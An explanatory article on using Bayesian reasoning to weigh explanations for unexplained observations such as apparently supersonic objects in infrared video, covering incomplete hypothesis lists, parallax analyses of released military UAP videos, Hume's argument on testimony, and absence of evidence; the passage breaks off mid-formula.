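# Choosing among explanations for an unexplained observation when the possible explanations are poorly specified

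## The question and the probability it needs

Choosing among explanations for an unexplained observation is a problem in epistemology, the philosophy of science and statistics. An observer has recorded something that no familiar explanation fits well, and must decide how strongly to believe each proposed explanation. The usual tool is Bayesian reasoning, which represents degrees of belief as probabilities and updates them by a fixed rule when evidence arrives. The rule gives clear answers if the observer has a complete list of explanations and each one assigns a definite probability to what the observer saw. Disputed observations rarely meet those conditions. People argued over explanations that were vague or that nobody had yet proposed for the neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light in 2011, the announcement of room-temperature nuclear fusion in 1989, the interstellar object 'Oumuamua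 and the long record of strange objects in the sky.

An invented case illustrates most of the problem. An infrared camera films an object crossing the sky. The observer estimates the object's distance, uses its motion across the picture to calculate its speed, and gets a supersonic result. Anything that moves through air faster than sound trails a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a boom, but nobody hears one in this case.

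The object may be slow and close, and the observer may have overestimated its distance. It may also be a fast aircraft of an ordinary kind, or an exotic craft of unknown origin and abilities. This list is almost certainly incomplete, since nobody can be sure of having thought of everything that could leave such a track on infrared film. The exotic craft explanation also predicts almost nothing. Such a craft might fly at any speed, loudly or in silence, so it is hard to think of a recording that would count against it. The absence of a boom is also part of the evidence, but it matters only to the extent that somebody was in a position to hear one.

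### Bayes' theorem and its terms

The prior probability of an explanation is its probability before the observer takes a given piece of evidence into account, and its posterior probability is its probability afterwards. A prior can draw on earlier experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, it should reflect whatever bears on an explanation's plausibility apart from the evidence at hand, such as how common a disease is among people like the patient, or whether a hypothesis offers a reasonable causal mechanism. Many Bayesians instead treat priors as personal degrees of belief, but the arithmetic is the same.

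The likelihood of an explanation is the probability of the evidence if that explanation is true. The term is easy to misread because "likely" and "probable" mean the same thing in everyday English, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls it unfortunate but by now unavoidable. In the entry's example, about 57% of the Americans who died in 2000 were 75 or older, but only about 8% of Americans in that age group died that year. Anyone who swapped the two figures would be wrong by a factor of seven. Similarly, a supersonic reading from the film may be quite probable if an exotic craft flew past, even though an exotic craft remains very improbable given that reading.

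Bayes' theorem connects the two quantities. For an explanation H and evidence E, with the upright bar read as "given":

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The awkward term is P(E), the overall probability of the evidence. To calculate it, the observer would have to add up contributions from every possible explanation, including those that nobody has thought of. There is a way round this for anyone content to compare explanations two at a time. Write the theorem once for H₁ and once for H₂, divide one equation by the other, and P(E) cancels:

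P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

This is the odds form of the theorem for a pair of explanations. On the right, the second bracket is the odds between the two explanations before the evidence, and the first is the ratio of their likelihoods, called the Bayes factor. The evidence affects the comparison only through this ratio. If both explanations make the evidence equally probable, the Bayes factor is 1 and the odds don't change, however striking the evidence is. If two pieces of evidence are independent of each other under each explanation, the observer can multiply their Bayes factors, and so can assess the speed first and the silence on the ground later.

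### The example in numbers

N stands for the slow nearby object with a misjudged distance, C for the fast conventional craft, and X for the exotic craft. O stands for "none of these", which philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis. The figures below only illustrate the reasoning and don't come from any survey of sightings.

| Explanation | Prior | Probability of the apparent speed | Product | Posterior, leaving O aside |
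|---|---|---|---|---|
| N: slow nearby object, distance misjudged | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | about 17% |
| C: fast conventional craft | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.045 | about 83% |
| X: exotic craft | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.00005 | about 0.09% |
| O: none of these | 0.0099 | unknown | unknown | – |

The priors are those of an observer who knows that the camera caught a small object but has not yet worked out its speed. Most such objects are slow and near. One of them would look supersonic only if the observer got the distance badly wrong, which the table assumes happens once in a hundred cases. A fast craft often flies below the speed of sound, so C gets 0.5. X also gets 0.5, but only for the sake of argument, because there is no theory of exotic craft from which to derive a figure.

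The three known products add up to 0.05405, and dividing each product by that sum gives the last column. The odds form shows how the speed measurement reverses the order of the two ordinary explanations. N was ten times as probable as C before the measurement, but the speed is fifty times as probable under C as under N, so C ends up five times as probable as N. This result depends heavily on the 0.01, though. If observers misjudged distances this badly five times in a hundred, N and C would be equally probable.

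Such errors occur. The Pentagon's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO) examined a well-known Navy video of an object that seems to race over the sea. AARO's *GoFast Case Resolution Card Methodology* (2025) attributes the apparent speed to motion parallax, which makes a slow or stationary object seem to move fast when the camera is moving, and finds nothing anomalous in the object's performance.

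Among the three listed explanations, the speed raises the probability of an exotic craft (X) about ninefold, from 0.01% to 0.09%, or about one chance in 1,100. The speed is therefore evidence for X in the sense that it makes X more probable. The Bayes factor for X over a misjudged distance (N) is 50, so somebody who compared only those two could truthfully report that the film favours an exotic craft by fifty to one. But the speed favours C over N by the same factor, so C is still 900 times as probable as X, as it was before the update. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the support that one item of evidence adds from the total support a hypothesis has, and arguing for X from the speed alone confuses the two.

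### Uncertainty within the list and about the list

Those percentages assume that the truth is N, C or X. The observer could not include O in the sum, because "none of these" does not specify how probable a supersonic reading would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as the normal situation, since the likelihood of the evidence given that every listed hypothesis is false can almost never be calculated. It also shows that allowing for unlisted explanations can lower the probability of a listed one but never raise it, so each posterior in the table is an upper limit. Given these priors, X has at most a 0.09% chance whatever O contains. C has at most an 83% chance, which is much less reassuring because the true figure could be well below that. The five-to-one ratio of C to N does not depend on O.

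So evidence can make a listed explanation improbable even if the list is incomplete, but making one probable requires some reason to think the list leaves out nothing important. Eliminating rivals does not provide that reason, because it only raises the remaining explanation's share of the probability that the true explanation is on the list.

The probabilities depend heavily on which explanations are listed. An observer who never thought of fast conventional craft (C) would divide the probability between N and X. N would rise from 17% to over 99%, and X would become six times as probable, at about 0.55%. The film and the likelihoods are the same as before, so the whole change comes from omitting C.

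Statisticians argued over this in a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted in *G.A. Barnard* (2015) on the blog Error Statistics. Dennis Lindley saw no difficulty. He held that a posterior describes how probability is divided among the hypotheses people have suggested, and if somebody suggests a brilliant new one tomorrow, "well of course we bring it in". George Barnard replied that probabilities calculated from different lists are then not comparable, since a probability of one third on one list need not justify the same conclusion or action as one third on another. Lindley is right about what the number means, but Barnard's complaint concerns how people use it. For the observer who forgot about C, "over 99%" is a correct conditional probability but would be a terrible guide to what was in the sky.

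The observer may face two kinds of uncertainty, which call for different remedies. First, the observer may not know which of the listed explanations is true. Bayes' theorem handles this kind, and a better measurement of the distance would quickly distinguish N from C. Second, the observer may not know whether the true explanation is on the list at all. Steele and Stefánsson call this limited awareness in *Beyond Uncertainty*, and they illustrate it with a conservationist who is thinking of releasing a moth to destroy an invasive cactus. She can assign probabilities to whether or not the moth will eat the cactus, but it never occurs to her that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself. Her two probabilities can't represent that danger, whatever their values, because neither possibility includes it.

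Evidence that strongly favours one listed explanation over another can mislead if the true explanation is not on the list. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, imagine a food inspector who tests restaurant dishes for salmonella. She assumes that her test strips are perfect, that 1% of dishes are infected in a careful kitchen, and that 20% are infected in a careless one. She orders five dishes and all five test positive. If the dishes are independent, the probability of that result is one in ten billion for a careful kitchen and about one in 3,000 for a careless one, a Bayes factor of 3.2 million. Even if her initial odds were 1,000 to one in favour of a careful kitchen, they would now be 3,200 to one against it. Then it occurs to her that the strips may be contaminated, in which case five positives were certain. Testing a sixth dish would not have helped her,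 because contaminated strips would make it test positive too, and she would multiply the odds against a careful kitchen by another twenty.

Five infected dishes out of five might have warned her, because that result was surprising even for a careless kitchen. Posterior probabilities don't show this, because they depend only on how the listed explanations compare with one another. If all three known likelihoods in the table were divided by a thousand, the last column would not change, although none of the three explanations would then give much reason to expect the film. Rachen (2013), in *Bayesian Classification of Astronomical Objects*, met the same problem in designing a method to sort the entries of sky catalogues into known classes. The method makes the class probabilities add up to one, so an object that fits every class badly can still be placed firmly in one of them. Rachen therefore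 also looks at the total probability of the data under all the known classes together, and takes a very low value as a sign of an "odd object". Most odd objects turn out to be instrument errors or catalogue faults. A few may be discoveries, but the low total is not enough to distinguish them from the errors.

A low total suggests that the list of explanations is incomplete but doesn't prove it, because a true explanation sometimes produces a rare result. The check can also miss an incomplete list, because a wrong list can fit the data well, as it would have if the inspector's strips had given one false positive in five.

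People seem to treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently when money is at stake. In *Three Layers of Uncertainty*, Aydogan, Berger and colleagues offered 125 students bets worth €20 or nothing on the colour of a card. In some bets the students knew that the deck had one of two compositions but not how probable each was. In others the deck probably had one of those two compositions but might have had a different one. On average, the students gave up 8.4% of their expected winnings to avoid not knowing how probable the two compositions were, and a further 5.3% to avoid the chance that neither was right. The experiment does not show whether the extra caution is reasonable.

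Formal theory has only recently addressed this second worry. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025) point out that theorists since Abraham Wald in 1950 have often assumed that the correct model is among those the decision maker has put forward, and they drop that assumption. Their decision maker judges each option by how badly it could turn out under any probability model, listed or not, but gives less weight to models that are further from the listed ones. This rule can make a choice more cautious, but it does not identify the missing explanation or give its probability, which is what the observer with the infrared film wants to know.

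Calling the filmed object unidentified means that the observer has not yet matched it to an explanation. This is a fact about the observer's knowledge, and it can change while the object stays the same. "Unidentified" has the same meaning in the official files on unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP), the current term for UFOs. Brown (2026) reported in August, in *The Pentagon has now released five batches of UAP files*, that hundreds of cases remain unresolved and that AARO has found no verifiable evidence that any case involved extraterrestrial beings or technology.

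## What was observed and what was only inferred

The infrared camera in the example recorded a bright patch moving across a grid of pixels, but it did not record a speed. If the observer badly overestimated the distance, there is no supersonic object to explain. An investigator has to weigh every strange explanation against the possibility that somebody misdescribed the event, which usually requires only an ordinary mistake.

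Pixels are closer to the raw record than speeds are, but they can mislead too. In one US military video from South Asia, an object seems to leave a trail. AARO thinks that the object was probably a commercial aircraft and that video compression produced the trail.

### How a distance becomes a speed

A camera measures directions, so it captures an object's motion as an angular speed. If the camera stays still, the object's speed across the line of sight is

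speed = angular speed × distance

with the angular speed in radians per second (a radian is about 57 degrees). Motion towards or away from the camera comes on top of this and hardly shows in the picture. The object's width follows the same rule, with the angle that its image spans in place of the angular speed. Suppose that the filmed object crosses the sky at 0.1 radians per second, or about six degrees, and that its image spans 0.005 radians, about half the width of the full Moon.

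| Assumed distance | Speed | Width | Possible object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 10 m/s | 0.5 m | bird |
| 1 km | 100 m/s | 5 m | large drone |
| 4 km | 400 m/s | 20 m | supersonic aircraft |

All three rows fit the same film. Size increases with speed, so the supersonic object is also a plausible size for an aircraft, and the observer can't detect a mistake from the picture.

The earlier priors and likelihoods assumed that the observer had a fairly good idea of the distance, and the whole case for a fast object came from that estimate. An observer with no idea of the distance has only the angular speed as evidence. If slow nearby objects and fast distant ones are equally likely to cross the picture at six degrees a second, the Bayes factor between the slow object (N) and the fast conventional craft (C) is 1, and the prior odds of ten to one in favor of N remain. N then has a probability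 of about 91% and C about 9%, while the exotic craft (X) stays at 0.01%.

An object's velocity is harder to infer from video when the camera is moving. In *Limits on Kinematic Inference from the PURSUE Airborne Sensor Videos*, Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2026) examined 112 military videos that the US government had released under PURSUE, its programme for publishing UAP records. From a moving aircraft, angular speed times distance gives only the sideways part of the object's velocity relative to the aircraft. To calculate the object's own velocity, an analyst needs the distance, the aircraft's velocity, the angle between the object's relative path and the line of sight, and the scale that converts pixels into degrees. None of the videos comes with all four. In *Scientists Just Analyzed More Than 100 UAP Videos* (Hanks, 2026), Kopparapu says that distance is perhaps the most important missing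 quantity.

In one clip an object crosses the frame in about a tenth of a second. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu calculated an angular speed of 2.1 radians per second from marks on the display that seem to give angles in degrees. The object's size and speed depend on its distance, which can't be determined from the clip. At 50 metres, the object would be about 60 centimetres across and moving at 105 metres per second relative to the aircraft, whose own flight could account for most of that speed. At one kilometre, it would be 12 metres across and moving at more than five times the speed of sound.

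An analyst can sometimes set an upper limit on an object's speed without knowing its distance. In another clip, an object passes over a cargo ship, which Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu take to be 150 to 200 metres long. If the object were as far away as the ship, its sideways speed relative to the aircraft would be 99 to 132 metres per second. If it were closer to the camera, it would be slower. Its sideways speed was therefore not supersonic.

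The Navy's "Go Fast" video of 2015 was easier to analyse because the display included the distance. AARO combined that distance with the camera's angles and placed the object at about 13,000 feet, although it seems to skim the sea. In a simplified calculation covering 13 seconds, the jet flew about 2,460 metres and the object moved about 265 metres, or roughly 45 miles per hour. The jet's heading is unknown, so AARO repeated the analysis for every possible heading. After allowing for a 69-mile-per-hour wind, it found that the object's own speed was between 5 and 92 miles per hour, but it still cannot say what the object was.

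Viewing geometry can create false impressions of more than speed. A 2013 video from Puerto Rico seems to show one fast object that splits in two and dives into the sea. AARO's *UAP Case Resolution Reports* describe a reconstruction of the flight path and camera angles in which two objects drift near each other at wind speed and never enter the water.

### Six objects at 480 miles per hour

On the night of 29 July 2025, a US military aircraft over the Persian Gulf filmed six small objects. The crew reported that they were spherical and heading southeast at an estimated 480 miles per hour. The report marks every figure for the objects' motion as an estimate and mentions no measured distance. Somebody typed the letter O for the zero in "480". A speed of 48 miles per hour would be more typical for a bird, but the official description of the video supports 480. Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and colleagues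 (2026), in *Six objects reported at 480 mph in a declassified military infrared video*, argue that the objects were most likely a small flock of birds.

Their main evidence does not depend on the distance. They followed the objects for about five seconds and measured each one's brightness in every frame. After removing slow changes, they found that each object brightened and dimmed at its own steady rate, between 7.1 and 7.9 times a second, out of step with the others.

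Video compression might have produced the flicker, because it processes frames in a repeating cycle of four. At about 30 frames a second, that cycle repeats 7.49 times a second, which is in the middle of the observed range. To test this, the researchers added six dots of constant brightness to the video, moving as the objects did. They compressed the file in the same way, measured the dots by the same method, and found that compression did not produce the flicker. The six objects also do not flicker together at one rate, as they should if the video were at fault.

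Haqq-Misra and colleagues then applied their method to infrared recordings of five flying animals from the Galileo Project, a Harvard-based group that monitors the sky for unusual objects. The animals' wings beat 3.4 to 10.0 times a second. Flapping changes a bird's brightness by changing its visible area and exposing warmer parts of its body. The comparison is imperfect because the Galileo cameras filmed the animals from below, while the aircraft filmed the six objects from above. Some animals also brighten twice per wingbeat, so the true wingbeat rate for the six objects could be half the measured rate. The full rate would fit ducks and wading birds, and half of it would fit terns, which nest on nearby islands.

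Parallax can account for the reported speed. Imagine an object hanging motionless in the air below the aircraft. As the aircraft flies forward, the part of the sea directly behind the object, as the camera sees it, shifts backwards. The object therefore seems to race across the water in the opposite direction to the aircraft, at

apparent speed = aircraft's speed × h / (H − h)

where h is the object's height and H is the aircraft's. If the object is three quarters as high as the aircraft, it seems to move three times as fast as the aircraft does. The researchers estimate that the aircraft was flying at 83 metres per second at a height of 5.8 kilometres, so a motionless object at that fraction of its height would seem to cross the sea at about 560 miles per hour. The crew's figure was 480. The researchers measured an apparent speed of 665, which puts a motionless object at about 4.6 kilometres.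 The direction fits as well, because the aircraft was flying northwest and the crew had the objects heading southeast.

The government redacted the aircraft's height, so Haqq-Misra and colleagues had to reconstruct it. They found the scale of the picture from the mapped buildings on a small island in view at the start of the video. At that scale the island's tower would be 86 metres tall, which agrees with the length of its shadow in a satellite image. They estimated the distances to the objects from how their apparent motion sped up as the aircraft approached. That step assumes that the objects themselves did not accelerate, but there are signs in the data that their own motion contributed. A rougher check, based on how quickly the island's image grew, gave a similar answer. On these estimates each object was at most about 30 centimetres across.

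The bird explanation also passed a test it could have failed. The air at 4.6 kilometres is normally about −15 °C, so a bird's plumage there would be much colder than the 33 °C water of the Gulf. The objects look bright against the water, so they could be cold birds only if the display showed colder things as brighter. A redaction hides the display setting, but the island's tower stood in air warmer than the water and looks dark against it, so the display did show colder things as brighter.

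The height is the biggest difficulty for the bird explanation. Few species fly at 4.6 kilometres, although trackers have recorded godwits at almost 6. The likely species also have wingspans of 57 to 93 centimetres, at least twice the estimated size. Such birds would fit the estimate only if they were flying almost straight across the camera's view, with their wings end-on to it, or if their wings did not show up on the display. A tumbling object could also flicker, and so could a propeller, because a camera that takes 30 frames a second can make a rapid rotation look slow. Haqq-Misra and colleagues answer that six birds are a simpler explanation than six tumbling objects flying together, each keeping its own steady rhythm. That seems right, but it is a judgement about plausibility that they do not quantify.

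Data that the government has withheld could refute the bird explanation. A measured distance might place the objects close to the sea surface, in which case they really did cross it at hundreds of miles per hour. The recorded display setting might be the opposite of the one the researchers inferred, which would make the objects warmer than the sea. The aircraft's logged altitude, track and speed would replace estimates with measurements, and the sensor's original frames would help show whether each wingbeat produced one pulse of brightness or two.

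In their November revision, the researchers also report beats of 2.3 to 11.8 per second from 27 objects in twelve other military videos. Seventeen of these pass a stricter test for distinguishing a beat from noise, and the researchers regard the other ten only as candidates. The rates are weaker evidence that the objects are birds than they may seem, because the method looks for rhythms between 1.5 and 14 per second. Birds' wingbeats cover much of that range, so almost any steady flicker it detected would have had a birdlike rate. The steadiness of the flicker and the separate rhythms of objects that fly together are better evidence.

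### Testimony and Hume's argument

The crew over the Gulf could have been honest and careful and still have been wrong about the speed, because what people perceive in the sky already includes a guess about distance. Frohlich, Christov-Moore and Reggente (2025), in *Predictive processing frameworks for perception can explain recent drone sightings*, point out that the sky offers few cues to distance and that many objects in it look like points, with no shape or texture, so the same light could be a drone, an airliner or Jupiter. They photographed an airliner about 50 kilometres away. A witness who thought it was above the town could check a flight-tracking app, find no aircraft overhead, and conclude that the light was not an aircraft. In late 2024 the FBI received more than 5,000 reports of mysterious drones, very few of which were confirmed as drones. Frohlich and colleagues suggest that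 the brain interprets such sparse signals to fit what it expects. They did not test this on witnesses, but distance in the sky is hard to judge even if they are wrong about the brain.

A witness who says that a light moved from the church tower to the treetops in three seconds is reporting something close to an observation. If the witness adds that the light was huge and two miles up, that is an inference.

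In 1748 the philosopher David Hume asked how much testimony can establish when the reported event is extremely improbable. His essay "Of Miracles" states that "no testimony is sufficient to establish a miracle" unless its falsehood would be even more miraculous. Earman (1993), in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, translates this into probabilities. If A is the event and t is the testimony, then the testimony makes A more probable than not exactly when

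P(t | A) / P(t | not A) > P(not A) / P(A)

The left side is the Bayes factor for the testimony, and the right side is the prior odds against the event. Suppose that the event has a prior probability of one in 100 million and that the witness would certainly report it if it happened. For the testimony to make the event more probable than not, the chance that the witness would give the same report if the event had not happened must be less than about one in 100 million, and few witnesses are that reliable about anything.

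Earman accepts the inequality but rejects Hume's stronger conclusions. Hume held that uniform past experience amounts to a "proof" against a miracle, which seems to mean a prior probability of zero, and no Bayes factor can raise a prior of zero. Earman objects that scientists don't reason this way, since they spend years and a lot of money looking for kinds of event, such as proton decay, that nobody has ever seen. If the prior is tiny but not zero, whether testimony can make a miracle probable depends on how often false reports arise, and probability theory doesn't guarantee that they are always common enough to outweigh the testimony. In *Hume's Abject Failure*, Earman says that any adequate theory of evidence must allow that evidence could establish even a UFO landing, while giving little credence to most actual claims of that kind. He agrees with Hume that no testimony so far has made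 a religious miracle probable.

Richard Price, a contemporary of Hume's, pointed out that people rightly believe a newspaper that prints the winning number in a huge lottery, although any particular number was very unlikely to win. Suppose there are a million tickets and the newspaper gets the number wrong once in a hundred times. A mistaken newspaper could have printed any of the other numbers, so the chance that it would wrongly print this one is only about one in 100 million. That is much smaller than the one-in-a-million chance that this number won, so the report is 99% likely to be true. False reports of things seen in the sky cluster around a few descriptions, such as a fast silent object or a hovering light, because birds, balloons and distant airliners repeatedly produce them. A false report of one of these is therefore much more probable than a particular misprint.

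### Evidence that rules out only chance

The physicist E. T. Jaynes applied similar reasoning to telepathy in *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003). He discussed experiments in which a Mrs Stewart tried to guess which of five cards had come up. Random guessing would have produced about 7,420 correct guesses in 37,100 trials. The experimenters reported 9,410.

The reported number of hits is almost 26 standard deviations above the expected number, so chance is not a serious explanation. A hypothesis that predicts the subject's hit rate has a Bayes factor over chance of about 10¹³⁶. Telepathy is one such hypothesis, but faulty records, a trick by the subject, or dishonesty by the experimenters would also produce the reported total.

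Suppose that before seeing the results, someone gives a probability of one in 10,000 to error or deception of this kind, one in 10 billion to telepathy, and nearly all the rest to chance. Suppose also that the reported scores are equally probable under error or deception and under telepathy. The data rule out chance, and its probability passes to the other two explanations in proportion to their priors. Error or deception becomes almost certain, while telepathy becomes 10,000 times as probable but only reaches one in a million.

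At her reported success rate, error or deception becomes as probable as chance after about 1,100 trials, and 10,000 times as probable after about 2,200. The remaining 35,000 trials, and any more of the same kind, hardly help to decide between deception and telepathy, because both predict the results equally well. Jaynes concluded that sensational results can strengthen a sceptic's belief in deception, and that experimenters who want to convince the sceptic must design the experiment so that deception is less plausible than telepathy.

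Jaynes's conclusion depends on his priors. The same scores would convince someone of telepathy if they trusted the experimenters enough to think telepathy more probable than error. That person and Jaynes would disagree more after reading the results than before, though neither would have made an arithmetic mistake. Suspicion turned out to be reasonable. In 1978 Betty Markwick reported evidence that Samuel Soal, one of the experimenters, had manipulated the records of his experiments with another subject, Basil Shackleton. That does not prove that he altered Mrs Stewart's scores, but it makes a one in 10,000 chance of deception look too low.

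### When a sceptic can still learn

The same reasoning can protect a false belief. Hume considered an Indian prince who had never been anywhere cold and did not believe reports that water could freeze. Hume thought that the prince "reasoned justly", but that very strong testimony could have persuaded him. Earman replies that Hume's own rule of induction would not have allowed testimony to persuade the prince, because his experience of water as a liquid was uniform.

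The prince may have trouble learning about ice even if his prior for it is above zero. Suppose he gives ice a probability of one in a million, and gives one in a thousand to travellers sharing a standing joke about solid water. If every new traveller is certain to tell the story under either explanation, the joke stays 1,000 times as probable as ice however many stories he hears. His probabilities are consistent, but he will keep favouring the wrong explanation as long as travellers' stories are his only evidence.

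The prince could reconsider his prior for ice. Earman points out that he had probably seen vapour condense and molten metal harden as they cooled, which gave him reason to think that cold might also make water solid. He could also hold the joke explanation to the same standard as ice. A shared joke becomes much less probable if travellers who have never met, and who gain nothing from lying, separately describe the same odd details, such as ice floating on water.

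Earman gives the arithmetic for independent witnesses. Suppose that each witness has probability p of reporting the event if it happened and probability q of reporting it if it did not. Then n witnesses who all report it multiply the odds in its favour by

(p / q)ⁿ

As long as p is larger than q, enough witnesses can make any event with a prior above zero more probable than not. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, nine witnesses are enough for an event with a prior of one in 100 million.

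The formula requires the witnesses' errors to be independent, and often they are not. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that a single cause, such as a hoax or a bright planet, would lead all of them to report an event that did not happen. However many witnesses there are, the probability of a unanimous false report is then at least one in 1,000, so their testimony can multiply the odds of the event by at most 1,000. Odds that began at one in 100 million cannot rise above about one in 100,000. A similar limit applied to the evidence from Mrs Stewart's thousands of guesses. They all reached the public through the same few experimenters, so the one-in-10,000 chance of error or deception meant that telepathy could become only about 10,000 times as probable.

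Additional witnesses or instruments help most if their errors would have different causes. A radar that measures distance can expose an error that every camera operator at the site would make, and so can a second camera far enough from the first. If the observer with the infrared film had placed a second camera 100 metres to the side, the directions from the two cameras to an object 100 metres straight ahead of the first would have differed by 45 degrees. For an object four kilometres away, they would have differed by only 1.4 degrees. This would have distinguished the slow, nearby bird from the distant supersonic aircraft, which another person watching from beside the first camera could not have done.

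## How missing side effects count as evidence

An observer with only one camera may still be able to check an object's speed, because a supersonic object makes a boom whatever its distance from the camera. In the example, nobody heard a boom. This makes a fast craft less likely, by an amount that depends on how likely such a craft was to produce a boom and how likely someone was to notice and report it.

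### Why an absence must count if a presence would

Let E stand for the detection of a side effect. The observer will either detect it or not, so for any explanation H,

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* points out that the prior probability of a hypothesis H is a weighted average of its two possible posteriors, one if the effect is detected and one if it isn't. An average lies between the values averaged, so if detecting the effect would raise the probability of H, failing to detect it must lower that probability, provided neither result was certain in advance. For example, if hearing a sonic boom would support the hypothesis that an object was a fast craft, hearing none counts against it.

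In the example, suppose the probability of getting no report of a boom is 0.99 if the object was slow and nearby (N) and 0.05 if it was a fast conventional craft (C). The remaining 0.01 under N allows for somebody mistaking thunder or a quarry blast for a boom. After the speed measurement, the probability of N was about 17% and that of C was about 83%.

| Explanation | Before the silence | Probability of no boom | Product | After the silence |
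|---|---|---|---|---|
| N: slow nearby object | 0.167 | 0.99 | 0.165 | about 80% |
| C: fast conventional craft | 0.833 | 0.05 | 0.042 | about 20% |

The Bayes factor of about 20 in favour of N turns odds of five to one for C into odds of about four to one for N. These figures exclude unlisted explanations and the exotic craft, because nobody can say how often the craft would be silent.

The theorem shows why the change is so large. Before asking anyone on the ground, the observer had a 79% chance of hearing about a boom, which would have raised the probability of C only from 83% to 99.8%. Silence had a 21% chance, so it had to lower the probability of C by much more to balance that gain.

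The 0.05 must be the probability of silence given both C and the supersonic reading, because the observer has already taken that reading into account. Many fast craft fly below the speed of sound and make no boom, but one of them would have looked supersonic only if the observer had also misjudged its distance.

### What makes an absence strong or weak

Suppose that an explanation predicts a side effect with probability s, that the detection probability is d, and that the rival explanation predicts no such effect. If false reports are equally common under both, failing to detect the effect multiplies the odds of the first explanation against its rival by

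1 − s × d

With s at 1 and d at 0.95, the odds fall to a twentieth. If either number is close to zero, they hardly move.

The rate of false reports cancels out of this formula, but it largely determines how strong a positive result is as evidence. A boom would have multiplied the odds for C by 0.95/0.01, or 95. If false reports were ten times as common, a boom would have multiplied the odds by less than ten, while silence would have lowered them by almost as much as before.

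The philosopher Elliott Sober used fossils to show that finding something can be much stronger evidence than failing to find it. If two species share an ancestor, intermediate forms once existed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that such forms existed if the species have separate origins, and that palaeontologists find one in a thousand of the intermediate forms that ever lived. Finding one doubles the odds in favour of common ancestry, but failing to find one reduces them by only 0.05%. Sober thinks people say absence of evidence is not evidence of absence because treating such a small difference as zero seems harmless.

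He also insists that the evidence include everything the observer found. A report of "no intermediate fossil" may leave out other fossils that bear on the question, and "no boom" may leave out a faint rumble that two people reported.

Historians have the same problem when a writer does not mention an event. Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* describes how the philosopher Timothy McGrew, in 2014, divided the detection probability for such cases into three parts: the probability that the writer noticed the event if it happened, the probability that the writer recorded it if they noticed it, and the probability that the record, if there was one, survived and is known to historians. Multiplying the three gives the probability that historians would have this evidence if the event had happened.

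The product of McGrew's three probabilities falls quickly as each one decreases. Suppose an event is as likely as not to have happened, and historians would almost certainly have no record of it if it never happened. If each of the three probabilities is 0.9, the lack of a record raises the probability that the event never happened from 50% to 79%. If each is 0.67, that probability rises to less than 60%.

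Milstead applies this to a Victorian argument about the Gospels. Walter Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospel of John, because the later historian Eusebius does not report that Papias mentioned it. The argument depends on the silence of both men. If the Gospel had authority, Papias would have had to notice this, write about it, and leave a text that survived long enough for Eusebius to read. The same three steps apply to Eusebius, so the argument needs six probabilities. If all six are 0.95, the argument is about as strong as McGrew's good case. If all six are 0.6, it raises the probability of its conclusion from 50% to about 51%.

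Several missing traces can together be strong evidence against an explanation even if each is weak evidence alone. Suppose a flood would have had a 0.3 probability of leaving a detectable trace at each of ten sites. If the sites are independent, the chance of finding nothing at any of them after a flood is 0.7¹⁰, or about one in 35. If something wiped out the traces everywhere, the sites are not independent, and finding nothing at all ten might be little more informative than finding nothing at one.

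### When the motto is right

The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" dates back to at least 1895, when the geologist Thomas Sheppard credited it to fellow geologist Dugald Bell. They were arguing about whether an ice sheet had carried foreign boulders to England. A critic had asked where the ice had left its terminal moraine, the ridge of debris that forms at the front of a glacier. Sheppard answered that someone had already identified a possible one, and that the lack of one would not prove there had been no ice.

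Two years later Bell himself argued from an absence. Some geologists thought the sea had once covered the land and drifting ice had dropped the boulders. Bell replied that the sea would have left traces in countless places, and he gave reasons for doubting that glaciers had later removed them. He was being consistent, because one moraine is much easier to miss than the traces of a sea all over the country.

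*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) states that absence of evidence is evidence of absence when the hypothesis is not already certain, the missing evidence would be more probable if the hypothesis were true than if it were false, and the reasoner takes account of everything relevant that is known. When these conditions hold, failing to find bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is evidence that no bear came.

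The motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is right if nobody looked for the evidence. Someone who stays indoors will see no tracks whether or not a bear came, so seeing none is no evidence either way. Likewise, a drug company that never checked for harmful side effects cannot cite its lack of evidence for them as even slight evidence that the drug is safe. The motto is also right if something would have hidden the evidence. Stephens imagines a friend at the cabin who always covers up bear tracks, so that snow without tracks is just as probable with a bear as without one.

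The motto is true but not very useful as a warning against deduction. Failing to find something does not prove that it is absent, and Stephens suggests that this is part of the motto's appeal. But few people who argue from a missing boom or a missing fossil need certainty, and their conclusion can be highly probable without it.

Missing evidence is harder to interpret when nobody had much chance of finding it. Many geologists think certain rocks form only when one tectonic plate slides under another, and these rocks are missing from the record before about a billion years ago. Some geologists infer that modern plate tectonics had not yet begun. Others think that erosion or a hotter Earth destroyed the rocks, or that the processes of the time did not form them. Brewer, a philosopher of science, argues that researchers are warranted in treating such an absence as evidence because doing so gives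 them a framework for investigating their other assumptions, such as how well the rocks survive. That is a good reason to investigate, but the absence becomes stronger evidence only if the investigation shows that the rocks would have survived.

### The fireball that should have been there

Fast flight has other side effects besides a boom. Loeb and Kirkpatrick calculated several in *Physical Constraints on Unidentified Aerial Phenomena*, a draft paper dated March 2023 and marked as under review. Avi Loeb is a Harvard astronomer who heads the Galileo Project, and Sean Kirkpatrick was then the director of AARO.

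An object with frontal area A, moving at speed v through air of density ρ, runs into a mass of air equal to Aρv every second. If it drags that air up to roughly its own speed, each kilogram gains an energy of ½v². The object therefore loses power to the air at a rate of

P = ½Aρv³

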